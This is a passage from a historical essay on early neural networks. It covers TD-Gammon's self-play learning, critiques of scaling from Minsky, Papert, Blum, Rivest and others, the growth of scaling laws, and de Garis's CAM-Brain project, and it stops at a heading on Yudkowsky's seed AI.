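The neural networks that propose AlphaEvolve's changes are enormous, but in the early 1990s a network with 10,000 weights was considered fairly large, and nobody knew whether the training methods would still work on much larger ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that networks could not explain structured thought at any size. Most other critics conceded that small networks could learn small tasks, but thought that scaling up would take too much time or data. The best evidence that these critics might be wrong was TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself.

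### How TD-Gammon learned

Backgammon is a race in which each player moves 15 checkers along a track of 24 points according to rolls of the dice, and the first to get them all off the board wins. A player who lands on an opponent's lone checker, called a blot, sends it back to the start, but can't land on a point where the opponent has two or more. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the work by about 400. This ruled out the deep searches that chess programs relied on, so a backgammon program had to be good at judging positions.

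Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, had already trained a network on experts' games to build Neurogammon, a backgammon program that won at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon, which Tesauro (1995) described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, did not learn from expert games. Its network took a description of the board and estimated each side's chances of winning. To choose a move, the program scored every position it could legally reach and picked the best one. It played both sides this way from the first game, when its weights were random and a game could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60.

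The result arrives only at the end, so the program has to work out which earlier positions deserve the credit or blame. Temporal-difference learning does this by comparing successive predictions. If the network gives White an even chance and then, one move later, thinks White is losing, its earlier estimate was probably too high. After each move the weights *w* change by:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

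Y(t) is the estimate for position *t*, and α is a small step size. The gradient ∇Y(k) shows how a small increase in each weight changes the estimate for position *k*. The number λ, between 0 and 1, makes the correction smaller for positions further in the past.

Suppose a toy network estimates White's chance of winning from two inputs, using the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^−s). One input is the number of White's blots, and its weight is still 0. The other is the number of White's checkers waiting to re-enter after a hit, and its weight is −1 because the network has already learned that these checkers hurt White's chances. Let α be 0.1 and λ be 0.7. The gradient for each weight is Y · (1 − Y) times that weight's input.

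| Position | Blots | Checkers waiting | Estimate | Gradient for the blot weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 (Black has hit a blot) | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | Not needed yet |

The estimate is the same in positions 1 and 2, so the first move changes nothing. The estimate then drops by 0.23. The sum over past positions is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.675, so the blot weight changes by 0.1 × (−0.23) × 0.675, or about −0.016. The other weight stays at −1 because no checkers were waiting in positions 1 and 2. A blot now slightly lowers White's estimated chance of winning, and the network has made this change before the game ends. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. If White loses from position 3, the difference is 0 − 0.27, which lowers both weights.

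### How well it played

The real network had 198 inputs, according to *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on this kind of learning. On each point, four units for each colour indicated how many checkers were there. One of the four marked a blot and another marked a blocked point. The network started with no strategy, but Tesauro had chosen a description of the board that made the important distinctions easy to detect.

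With 40 hidden units, the intermediate units between input and output, the network had about 8,000 weights. After 200,000 games by Tesauro's account, or 300,000 by the textbook's, it played about as well as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, which described features such as the strength of a blockade, and later a short search. The textbook lists the results against leading human players:

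| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Result | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80 | 300,000 | −13 in 51 games | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 40 | 800,000 | −7 in 38 games | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | −1 in 40 games | −0.03 |

Version 3.0 later won a 20-game match by 6 points. These matches were short for a game with so much luck, but expert analysis supported the results. Kit Woolsey, then one of the top players in the world, studied dozens of the program's games and judged its positional sense far better than his own. Its weakness was in technical endings that a person could calculate.

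The table can't show how much of the improvement came from scale, because the features and the search changed too. Tesauro's experiments without the added features are better evidence. In those, performance improved substantially as the network and the number of training games grew.

Experts also learned from the program. For 30 years nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by leaving a blot on a valuable point and hoping that the opponent would miss it. TD-Gammon rated moving one of the checkers at the back more highly, and within a few years the old opening had almost vanished from tournaments. Players adopted the new opening because they trusted "rollouts", in which the program played each option to the end thousands of times with different dice. They didn't rely on the network's weights, though Tesauro could see patterns in them that resembled useful features.

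### Why the method did less well elsewhere

Backgammon suited self-play unusually well. The dice force a learner into positions it would not have chosen, whereas in a game without chance a program can settle on a bad strategy that happens to work when it plays itself. Even two players moving at random will eventually finish a game of backgammon, so there is always a result to learn from. Small changes in a position usually make only a small difference to the chance of winning. A weighted sum of the inputs also plays better than a human beginner. TD-Gammon learned this sum in its first few thousand games, and then exceptions to it that depended on the rest of the board.

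In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) tested how much the game itself contributed to TD-Gammon's success. They used a similar network with 3,980 weights but no temporal-difference learning or backpropagation. They made each challenger by adding random noise to the current champion's weights. If the challenger won nearly all of a few games against the champion, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained. Pollack and Blair concluded that Tesauro's learning method had helped but was not essential. They gave more credit to self-play, which always supplies an opponent of the right strength, and to how often a lucky roll reverses a game. But their player was still far below grandmaster level, so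 the experiment explains TD-Gammon's early progress better than its eventual strength.

Sebastian Thrun got much weaker results in chess. *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* describes his program NeuroChess, which was given more expert knowledge than TD-Gammon's first version. A chess-program expert designed its 175 inputs by hand, and a second network learned from 120,000 expert games how positions tend to develop. Training took up to two weeks on as many as 20 workstations. NeuroChess then won 316 of 2,400 games, about 13%, against the free program GNU-Chess when both searched equally far ahead. It won 11 games when GNU-Chess searched twice as far ahead.

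NeuroChess tended to bring its queen to the centre early, which is usually reckless. It had learned from grandmasters' games that a central queen goes with winning, but not that grandmasters move the queen there only when it will be safe. It was also slow, because evaluating a position with a large network took about a hundred times as long as with the simple formula in GNU-Chess, which could use the time saved to search.

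Outside games, Boyan and Moore (1994) showed in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that combining reinforcement learning with a network could produce an entirely wrong strategy even on easy problems. Sutton (1995), in a reply also called *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reported success on all the control tasks Boyan and Moore had tried. Instead of a network in which every weight affects every answer, Sutton used a code in which each situation uses only a few weights, so learning about one situation disturbed the others less.

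In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, and it beat the leading conventional program. It combined a much larger network with search. It also added random noise to its choice of moves, and Tesauro had expected a learner to need something similar in games without dice.

### Minsky and Papert's warning about toy problems

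In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that networks without hidden units could not learn some simple tasks. Connectionists replied that the proof did not apply to networks with hidden units, which they now knew how to train. Minsky and Papert added a chapter to the 1988 reissue of their book, *Perceptrons*, to explain why they were still unconvinced. They worried, as Papert (1988) wrote in *One AI or Many?*, that the new work "might be built on quicksand", because it rested on toy-sized problems and no theory showed that the methods would still work at a realistic size.

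Papert's example was a network that learned whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, were different. A single unit with weights *a* and *b* and threshold θ can't do this. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so a > θ and b > θ, and stay off when both are 0, so θ ≥ 0. Then a + b > θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1. A network with a hidden layer did learn the task, but needed 2,232 repetitions. Papert pointed out that responding to either input alone is much easier to learn. He and Minsky had proved, for the simpler networks, that combining two tasks in one network could multiply the difficulty by an arbitrarily large factor.

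Gerald Tesauro found evidence for this warning before he built TD-Gammon. In *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning* (1988), he and Bob Janssens trained networks on parity, a larger version of the same task, in which the network has to tell whether an odd number of inputs are 1. Training time grew roughly as 4^n for *n* inputs, so going from two inputs to eight made it about 4,000 times longer.

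Parity is still hard to learn by gradient descent from examples alone. Changing any one input reverses the answer, so a network that has found part of the pattern gets no better at the task. Partial knowledge helps much more in backgammon, where a player who knows only that blots are bad can win games. It also helps with most of the tasks that people later gave to large networks, such as recognizing objects or predicting text. Minsky and Papert were right that some tasks scale terribly, but those tasks turned out to be atypical.

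Papert thought AI researchers should study this kind of difference between tasks. He accused both connectionists and symbolic researchers of looking for one universal mechanism, which he compared to explaining a tiger's stripes by the origin of life. The search for a general mechanism has gone much further than he expected, as networks of the same basic type now handle text, images and sound. But knowing the mechanism doesn't explain why a network learns backgammon easily and parity hardly at all.

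### Blum and Rivest's proof that training can be hard

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest gave a more formal reason for doubt in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988). Their network had any number of inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, all with hard thresholds. They proved that deciding whether some set of weights gets every example in a given list right is NP-complete. Computer scientists believed that any method for solving an NP-complete problem would sometimes need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Since even a three-unit network could be this hard to train, training one with thousands of units looked hopeless.

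The proof is correct, but it concerns the hardest possible sets of examples and requires weights that fit every example perfectly. TD-Gammon did not need a perfect fit. It could choose between good moves even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, because the positions it compared on any turn were very similar, and so were its errors. If two moves are really worth 0.30 and 0.28 points, and the network estimates 0.42 and 0.40, it still picks the better one.

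The proof also assumes a network of fixed size. Blum and Rivest showed that a richer representation could make a hard training problem easy. Suppose each of the two hidden units fires when its weighted sum of the inputs is above 0, and the output unit should fire when exactly one of them does. In that case one sum is positive and the other negative, so their product is negative. Multiplying out the two sums gives a single weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. A designer can therefore supply these products, about 5,000 for 100 inputs, and train a single unit instead. An efficient method for finding the weights of a single unit already existed.

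In practice, adding hidden units has a similar effect, so greater size often helps training, although it had looked like an obstacle. Roi Livni, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ohad Shamir demonstrated this in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) with examples generated by a known network. Gradient descent often failed to fit a new network of the same size to these examples, even though suitable weights had to exist, but it succeeded with a larger network. A larger network has many more sets of weights that work, so training is more likely to reach one. Theorists later proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent can make a sufficiently wide network fit its training examples.

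### New learning that erases old

Training the three-unit bird network on ostriches alone made it forget that robins fly. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described a realistic experiment with the same problem in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 1 + 6, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the sums that include a 2. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse at first.

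People forget too, but much less abruptly. In a second experiment, McCloskey and Cohen imitated a classic memory test in which people learn a list of word pairs, then a second list that pairs the same first words with different ones. After learning the second list, people still remembered about half of the first, while the network retained almost none of it.

This was a serious objection for anyone who wanted a machine to accumulate knowledge over a lifetime, as Lenat wanted Cyc to do. The usual remedy, as with the bird network, was to mix old examples with new ones. Builders of large language models also avoid most of the problem this way, by shuffling their training text. This doesn't help much when somebody wants to add a few facts later without repeating the original training.

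The effect is still large in that case. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts, then tested it on general questions it could previously answer. When they adjusted all the weights, its score fell by 89%. They then used a model with a large table of memory entries, where each input activates only a few. They changed only the entries that the new facts used unusually heavily. The score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. Like Sutton's code in 1995, this makes storage more local and so moves it somewhat towards the explicit end of the scale.

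The training method also affects how much a network forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, compared training a model to copy correct answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own answers and gets a reward for good ones. Both methods taught the new task, but reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. The further training moved a model's answers on the new task from those it would have given before, the more it forgot. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Shenfeld and colleagues, extended the idea to tasks without a reward. The model learns from answers it gives when shown an example, and these stay close to its usual way of answering. A single model could learn several skills in succession with little loss of the earlier ones. Engineers can therefore now reduce McCloskey and Cohen's problem, although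 ordinary retraining still causes it.

### How much data a blank network needs

Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat argued in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992) that networks with little built-in structure would need unrealistic amounts of data. They separated a learner's average squared error, apart from noise in the data, into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

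Bias is the difference between a learner's average prediction, over many possible training sets, and the right answer. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A rigid learner that always predicts 8 has a bias of −2 and no variance, so its squared error is 4. A flexible learner predicts 6, 10 or 14 equally often, depending on its training set. It has no bias, but its variance is (16 + 0 + 16)/3, or about 10.7. If variance falls in proportion to the amount of data, the flexible learner needs about three times as much data to have a lower error than the rigid one.

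For a hard problem such as vision, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat thought the factor would be far too large. They argued that designers would have to build in the right structure, which would introduce bias but do little harm if the assumptions were correct. They concluded that the main challenge was representation rather than learning. This was close to Minsky's view that even a neutral-looking network contains an assumption about similarity. Many successful networks of the period had such structure built in. Those that read handwritten digits, for example, were designed to detect the same small shapes everywhere in the image.

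TD-Gammon avoided the problem because it could generate as many games as it needed. For images and text, researchers solved it by collecting far more data. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared networks designed for images with a transformer, which had much less built-in knowledge of them. The transformer did slightly worse after training on about 1.3 million images, but better with up to 300 million. Geman and his colleagues were right about the trade-off but underestimated how much data people would one day have. They had also expected variance to rise as a network grew, but in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), Brady Neal and colleagues found that bias and variance could both fall.

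Networks still need far more data than people do. A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organizers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on that amount. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, roughly 100,000 times as much. Some of the gap comes from training methods suited to plentiful text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues limited their training data to 200 million tokens but not their computing power. They repeated the data, penalized large weights much more strongly than usual, and combined several large models. They estimated that they could match the results of a standard method trained on about five times as much data, a useful saving that closes only a small part of the gap.

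### The Dreyfus brothers on generalizing as people do

Even a network with enough data might draw the wrong conclusions from it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and Stuart Dreyfus, an engineer, raised this objection in *Making a Mind versus Modelling the Brain* (1988), which appeared in the same issue of the journal *Daedalus* as Papert's essay. They had long argued that nobody could write common sense down as rules, so they were more sympathetic to networks than to symbolic AI. But they saw a difficulty in the usual claim that a network generalizes by treating new inputs like old ones of the same type:

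1. Any set of examples is consistent with many ideas of what counts as the same type.
2. The designer has one of these in mind, and counts the network as successful if it picks that one.
3. If the designer builds in the intended idea, the network shows the designer's intelligence, and will lack the common sense to adapt to other situations.
4. If not, the network may pick an idea that no person would.
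5. To share people's sense of what is similar and appropriate, a network might therefore need a brain's size and structure, and also human needs, emotions and a human body.

NeuroChess illustrates the fourth step. "A queen in the centre is good" and "a queen in the centre is good if it is safe" both fitted the grandmasters' games well, but the network learned the first, which no strong player would choose. Something similar happened later with image networks. In a 2018 study, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and standard networks on a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture. People went by the shape and called it a cat, while the networks tended to rely on the texture and classify it as an elephant.

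The fifth step has held up less well. ViT-22B, a vision network with 22 billion weights that Google researchers described in 2023, chose shape over texture 87% of the time, compared with about 96% for people and 20% to 30% for most earlier networks. It had no body, and its structure was not much like a brain's. Language models learn much about what people find similar from the text people write. They also get direct help from people's ratings of their answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on such ratings, and people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of a model with 175 billion that had not been trained this way.

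The brothers could fairly answer that such ratings put the trainer's sense of what is appropriate into the network, which they had said someone would have to do. But people can rate answers on any subject, so the ratings don't confine the network to one task, contrary to what the brothers expected. The remaining part of their objection is that success on familiar examples never proves that a network has learned the intended idea.

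### Moravec's estimate of a brain's computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, attributed AI's slow progress to researchers' use of computers about as powerful as an insect's brain. The cost of computing fell enormously from 1960 to 1990, but AI researchers mostly bought cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones. A typical AI program still had about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) of computing power in 1990, but this rose to 500 MIPS by 1998.

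In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match a human brain. He started with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement. Robot vision programs did a similar job.

1. The retina makes about a million detections in each image, and handles about ten images a second.
2. A program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so it needs 100 million per image and a billion per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
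3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec expected home computers to reach this figure before 2030. As a check, he calculated that Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS for chess, about a thirtieth of the estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess.

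That check is weak, because nobody had measured the fraction. The result of the third step also depends heavily on whether the retina and brain are compared by size or by number of neurons. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many, so scaling by neurons would reduce the answer to a million MIPS. Moravec's estimate also assumes efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. It allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one, so it gave little encouragement to projects such as CAM-Brain that set out to build a brain from artificial neurons.

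The idea that AI lacked computing power was unpopular when Moravec first proposed it as a student. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Papert made a similar argument in 1988, pointing out that the celebrated new networks ran on small computers and could have run in 1970.

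Moravec's hardware forecast was good. The RTX 5090, a graphics card Nvidia released for home computers in 2025, can do about 10^14 calculations a second, though only on work it can split into many parallel parts. He also foresaw that large computers would do the training and that customers would get copies of the finished program. But his figure was for running a mind and didn't include the computing needed to train it.

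### From learning curves to scaling laws

Researchers at Bell Labs had a practical reason to predict the effect of more training. One of their networks for reading handwritten digits would take three weeks to train on a full set of 60,000 examples, and they wanted to know beforehand whether it was worth the time. Choosing the best network after a short run was risky, because one that did better with 10,000 examples could do worse with 50,000. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, proposed fitting a curve to several small runs instead. For *n* training examples, they assumed:

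- error on new examples = a + b/n^α
- error on the training examples = a − b/n^α

The two errors approach the same limit, *a*, from opposite sides. Their sum is always 2*a*, and the difference between them shrinks as 2*b*/n^α. Suppose a network trained on 10,000 examples has an error of 3% on new examples and 1% on the training set, and with 20,000 examples these become 2.5% and 1.5%. The sum is 4% both times, so the limit is 2%. The difference halved from 2% to 1% when the data doubled, so α is 1. With 60,000 examples the difference should be a sixth of 2%, or 0.33%, so the error on new examples should be about 2.17%.

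Cortes and colleagues used three smaller runs to predict that the new network's error would be less than half that of the older design. They then trained it on all 60,000 examples, and the result agreed well with the prediction. This was early evidence that improvement with scale could be regular enough to plan around. The evidence was limited, though, because each curve described one network on one task, and under each curve the error could never fall below *a*, however much data was added. On the harder tasks the team tried, this limit was higher and the networks approached it more slowly.

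Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found similar curves for translation, speech and images in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect of size as well as data in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using networks with between about a thousand and 1.5 billion weights. They tracked each network's loss, which is lower when the network assigns a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. When computing was used as efficiently as possible, each tenfold increase in computing cut the loss by about 11%, over many powers of ten. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in computing to train a larger network.

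Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they fitted a formula with the same shape as the Bell Labs curve, plus a term for the number of weights, *N*. With *D* for the number of training tokens, it was:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

DeepMind compared its existing model, Gopher, with a new one, Chinchilla, which was trained with about the same amount of computing but had a quarter of the weights and nearly five times as much training text.

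| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Total predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test, as the formula implied. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later found errors in the fitted numbers, but their corrected formula still implies that Chinchilla should do better. Gopher had been trained on too little data, much as Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat would have suspected. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 calculations. A computer with the power Moravec thought sufficient for a human mind would have needed more than 180 years to do them.

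OpenAI used the Bell Labs method on a far larger scale for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. Predicting specific abilities was harder. On one test, which asked whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

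## CAM-Brain: an attempt to evolve an artificial brain

In 1993, Hugo de Garis of ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, set out to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. His project, CAM-Brain, was the decade's most direct attempt to reach brain-like intelligence with networks that no one would understand. He planned to breed small circuits by simulated evolution, then join tens of thousands of them into a brain that would control a robot kitten.

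The idea came from Lizzy, a simulated four-legged animal de Garis had made for his doctorate. He evolved a separate small network for each of its behaviours, such as walking, turning and pecking at food, and others to detect prey, mates and predators. In *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis (1996) recalled that almost every network he tried to evolve worked. But each one slowed the simulation on his Macintosh, which could handle only about a dozen, so he decided he needed special hardware.

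### How a circuit grows

CAM stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change state at each tick of a clock, following fixed rules that depend on their neighbours. De Garis first wrote the rules by hand, 11,000 for a flat grid and more than 140,000 for a three-dimensional one, which was far too many to build into chips. His group then switched to a much simpler model, which de Garis and Korkin (2001) describe in *An artificial brain*. Each circuit, or module, grows in a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells:

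1. The program generates a random string of about 91,000 bits, called a chromosome. Some of the bits determine where the neurons go, and every cell in the cube gets six more, one for each face.
2. Each neuron turns the cells around it into the beginnings of axons, which carry signals away, or dendrites, which bring signals in. The bit on each face determines which.
3. At every tick, a blank cell next to an axon or dendrite joins it if the bit on the face between them is 1. This continues for several hundred ticks, until the branches have no more room to grow.
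4. Signalling then starts. Where an axon touches a dendrite, pulses cross over to the dendrite's neuron, and each pulse adds 1 to the neuron's counter or subtracts 1. When the counter passes a threshold, usually 2, the neuron fires and the counter returns to zero.
5. The machine feeds in a test input and compares the output with a target that an engineer has specified. The result is a single number, the module's fitness.
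6. A genetic algorithm does this for about 100 chromosomes, discards the least fit and replaces them with altered copies of the others. After several hundred generations, it keeps the best module.

Evolving one module could require 60,000 rounds of growing and testing. This took up to 69 minutes on MIT's CAM-8, a computer designed for cellular automata, and at that rate 10,000 modules would have taken about 500 days. Michael Korkin's company, Genobyte, built a faster computer, the CAM-Brain Machine, from 72 chips with reprogrammable circuits. It updated every cell in the cube at once and could evolve a module in a few seconds. To run a whole brain, it would load the stored modules into the same chips one after another, run each briefly, and save its output for the modules connected to it.

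### The argument for building without understanding

De Garis gave this argument for his method in 1996:

1. A brain with billions of artificial neurons is probably too complex for people to design.
2. A genetic algorithm selects circuits by their fitness alone, so nobody has to know how they work.
3. As long as fitness keeps rising, the complexity inside the circuits doesn't matter.
4. People can therefore build systems that are too complex for them to design.

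He called this "complexity independence" and admitted that it might not be good science, because the products tended to be black boxes. Yudkowsky took the opposite view, that people had to program thought deliberately.

The third step depends on fitness continuing to rise, but a genetic algorithm can get stuck when no small change improves any of its circuits. De Garis thought this was unlikely in three dimensions, where a neuron could have hundreds of connections and losing one would hardly matter. He tested part of this idea by evolving circuits to have as many connections as possible. Doubling the space roughly doubled the number of connections. This showed that there was room for them, but not that they would do anything useful.

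The argument also applies only to the inside of a module. People still had to decide what each module should do and how to connect it to the others, which amounts to designing a brain. De Garis had considered evolving these connections too, but in the later plan human "brain architects" would design them. In the profile *Hugo de Garis*, he conceded that "we still haven't a clue how the brain works".

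### What the modules could do

De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, reported results from software simulations of single modules:

| Module | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Output 30 zeros, 20 ones and 20 zeros | Perfect after about 150 generations |
| Longer timer | Output five such blocks over 110 ticks | 95.7% of the maximum score |
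| Pattern detector | Fire more for a repeating 111000 than for a repeating 1111100000 | 48 more pulses in 90 ticks |
| Line detector | Fire more for a line moving down a grid than for random dots | 35 more pulses in 90 ticks |

An engineer had to choose each fitness measure carefully. If every correct tick of the timer's output had earned one point, a circuit that never fired would have scored 50 out of 70. The team instead gave three points for each correct 1, one for each early 0 and two for each late 0, so such a circuit scored only 70 out of 130.

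The line detector shows how a fitness measure can be too easy to satisfy. The team compared it to cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in cats' brains, which respond to lines moving at a particular angle and speed. But the test used only one moving line and random dots. The line's movement repeated every 12 ticks and the dots had no such pattern, so a circuit that responded to any repeating input could have scored just as well. The team had "no idea" how the circuit worked, so they could not rule this out by examining it. The Dreyfus brothers had predicted that a network could fit its examples without learning the intended idea.

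Each module's abilities were also limited. De Garis and Korkin's best module followed an irregular target curve fairly well for a while and then diverged from it. They proposed dividing long movements into slices and evolving a module for each slice, which would give people even more modules to specify. They estimated that an engineer would need 30 minutes to think of a module's function and fitness measure. For 64,000 modules this comes to 32,000 hours, and they planned on 16 people working for two years. The estimate left out the time needed to make the modules work together.

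### Why working modules can fail together

Another of the simulated modules had to detect whether two inputs differed, the same task as in Papert's example. It evolved in about 20 generations and scored 240 out of 256. The model made this task easy because a dendrite cell that receives two signals passes on a pulse only when exactly one of them is 1. Evolution only had to bring both inputs to the same dendrite. The published outputs are exactly what a single dendrite cell would produce if input A took 7 ticks to arrive and input B took 8.

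This one-tick delay did little harm in the tests, where each input was a steady stream of 1s or 0s. But the line detector settled into alternating 1s and 0s when it received random dots. Suppose an architect uses the other module to check whether two line detectors disagree, and both are producing the same alternating signal:

| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
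| Signal from B, one tick late | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output indicates constant disagreement, although the two detectors agree perfectly. Each module did well on its own test. An engineer who noticed the fault could add alternating signals to the test and evolve the module again, but a brain with thousands of modules would have a vast number of combinations to check.

The machine also cleared all signals from a module between tests, because pulses could keep circulating after an input stopped. In a working brain, these leftover pulses could affect the response to the next input. De Garis's team hoped to use them as a form of memory, but a module that had evolved without them might behave differently when they were present.

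In a February 2000 email, de Garis called fitting 64,000 modules together his biggest challenge and said he had no experience yet of combining many. In *Coordination of Multiple Behavior Modules Evolved on CAM-Brain* (2001), Kim and Cho combined a few modules to control a simulated robot. They evolved one to avoid obstacles and another to follow light, and programmed two more by hand, for going straight and recharging the battery. The robot started with enough power for 2,500 steps and lasted 4,942, so it had recharged.

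However, Kim and Cho's modules did not have to process one another's signals. A hand-designed controller chose one module at a time, using explicit conditions such as "obstacles are close", and Kim and Cho set its five parameters by trial and error. Their robot shows that evolved modules could be useful in a hybrid system, but it does not show that thousands of them could work together as a brain.

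### What the project built before the money ran out

In the 1997 update *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, the group expected to finish the machine by the summer of 1998, a design for a 10,000-module brain by the end of that year, and the kitten by April 1999.

| | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Ready by summer 1998 | In use for research from December 1999 |
| Neurons | A billion by 2001 | Room for about 75 million, in separate modules of about 1,000 |
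| Modules | 10,000, later 64,000, working together | Experiments on single modules |
| Robot kitten | Finished by April 1999, later by about 2002 | It never got its artificial brain |

The machine could hold 75 million neurons, but a brain that size would have been too slow by the group's own standard. They estimated that controlling a robot required at least 50 ticks per module, ten times a second, or 500 ticks a second. The machine could update 130 billion cells a second, which gives about 147 ticks a second for 64,000 modules of 13,824 cells each. It could have run about 19,000 modules at the required speed, which was still far more than anyone had tried to combine.

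The first experiments on the real machine still dealt with individual modules. In *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)*, De Garis, De Penning and colleagues (2001) wrote that the modules had to evolve well enough before anyone could build a brain from them.

By then de Garis had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which bought a machine for half a million dollars. In *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, posted by the writer Damien Broderick (2002), de Garis gives his side of what followed. The machine arrived in the summer of 2000, but the building had inadequate air-conditioning and the power often failed. It worked after a move to another building, but Starlab had not paid for it in full, and the colleague who had designed the hardware switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in June 2001. De Garis had seen the machine running for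 only about a month, and he blamed both the colleague and Starlab's chief executive.

The bankruptcy explains why the work stopped, but not why the group had so little experience of combining modules after eight years. They had always intended to start with systems of about ten modules, and the old CAM-8 could have evolved that many in half a day. But de Garis never got to use the new machine long enough to find out how far the method could go. The technical problems were serious and unsolved, but nobody had shown they were insoluble. In 2008 de Garis received a four-year grant to build an artificial brain in China, and he retired in 2010.

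### Evolving modules and training a whole network

If one part of a network sends its signals a tick late and causes errors in the final output, backpropagation can change that part or the parts that receive its signals. Nobody has to decide what each part should do. In CAM-Brain, each module had its own target, and no score for the kitten's behaviour could change the modules in its brain.

Gradient descent also gets a correction for every weight from each test, while CAM-Brain's genetic algorithm got only one number for the whole circuit. Even 60,000 tests gave it only 60,000 numbers to set 91,000 bits. De Garis could not simply switch to gradient descent, because his neurons had hard thresholds and sent only single pulses.

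Evolution can work on much larger networks when the score depends on what the whole network does. In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber evolved networks with more than four million weights that played some Atari games as well as networks trained by gradient-based methods. Researchers have also continued to grow networks with cellular automata, as in *HyperNCA* (2022).

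CAM-Brain's failure is therefore weak evidence against connectionist designs in general. De Garis was right that people could build useful networks too complex for them to understand, as engineers now do with large language models. His project is better evidence against assembling a mind by hand from parts that nobody understands. CAM-Brain's engineers would have had to specify tens of thousands of parts, much as Lenat's team entered facts into Cyc, but they could not have inspected a part's reasoning when something went wrong.

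## Yudkowsky's seed AI: why self-improvement seemed to need readable code

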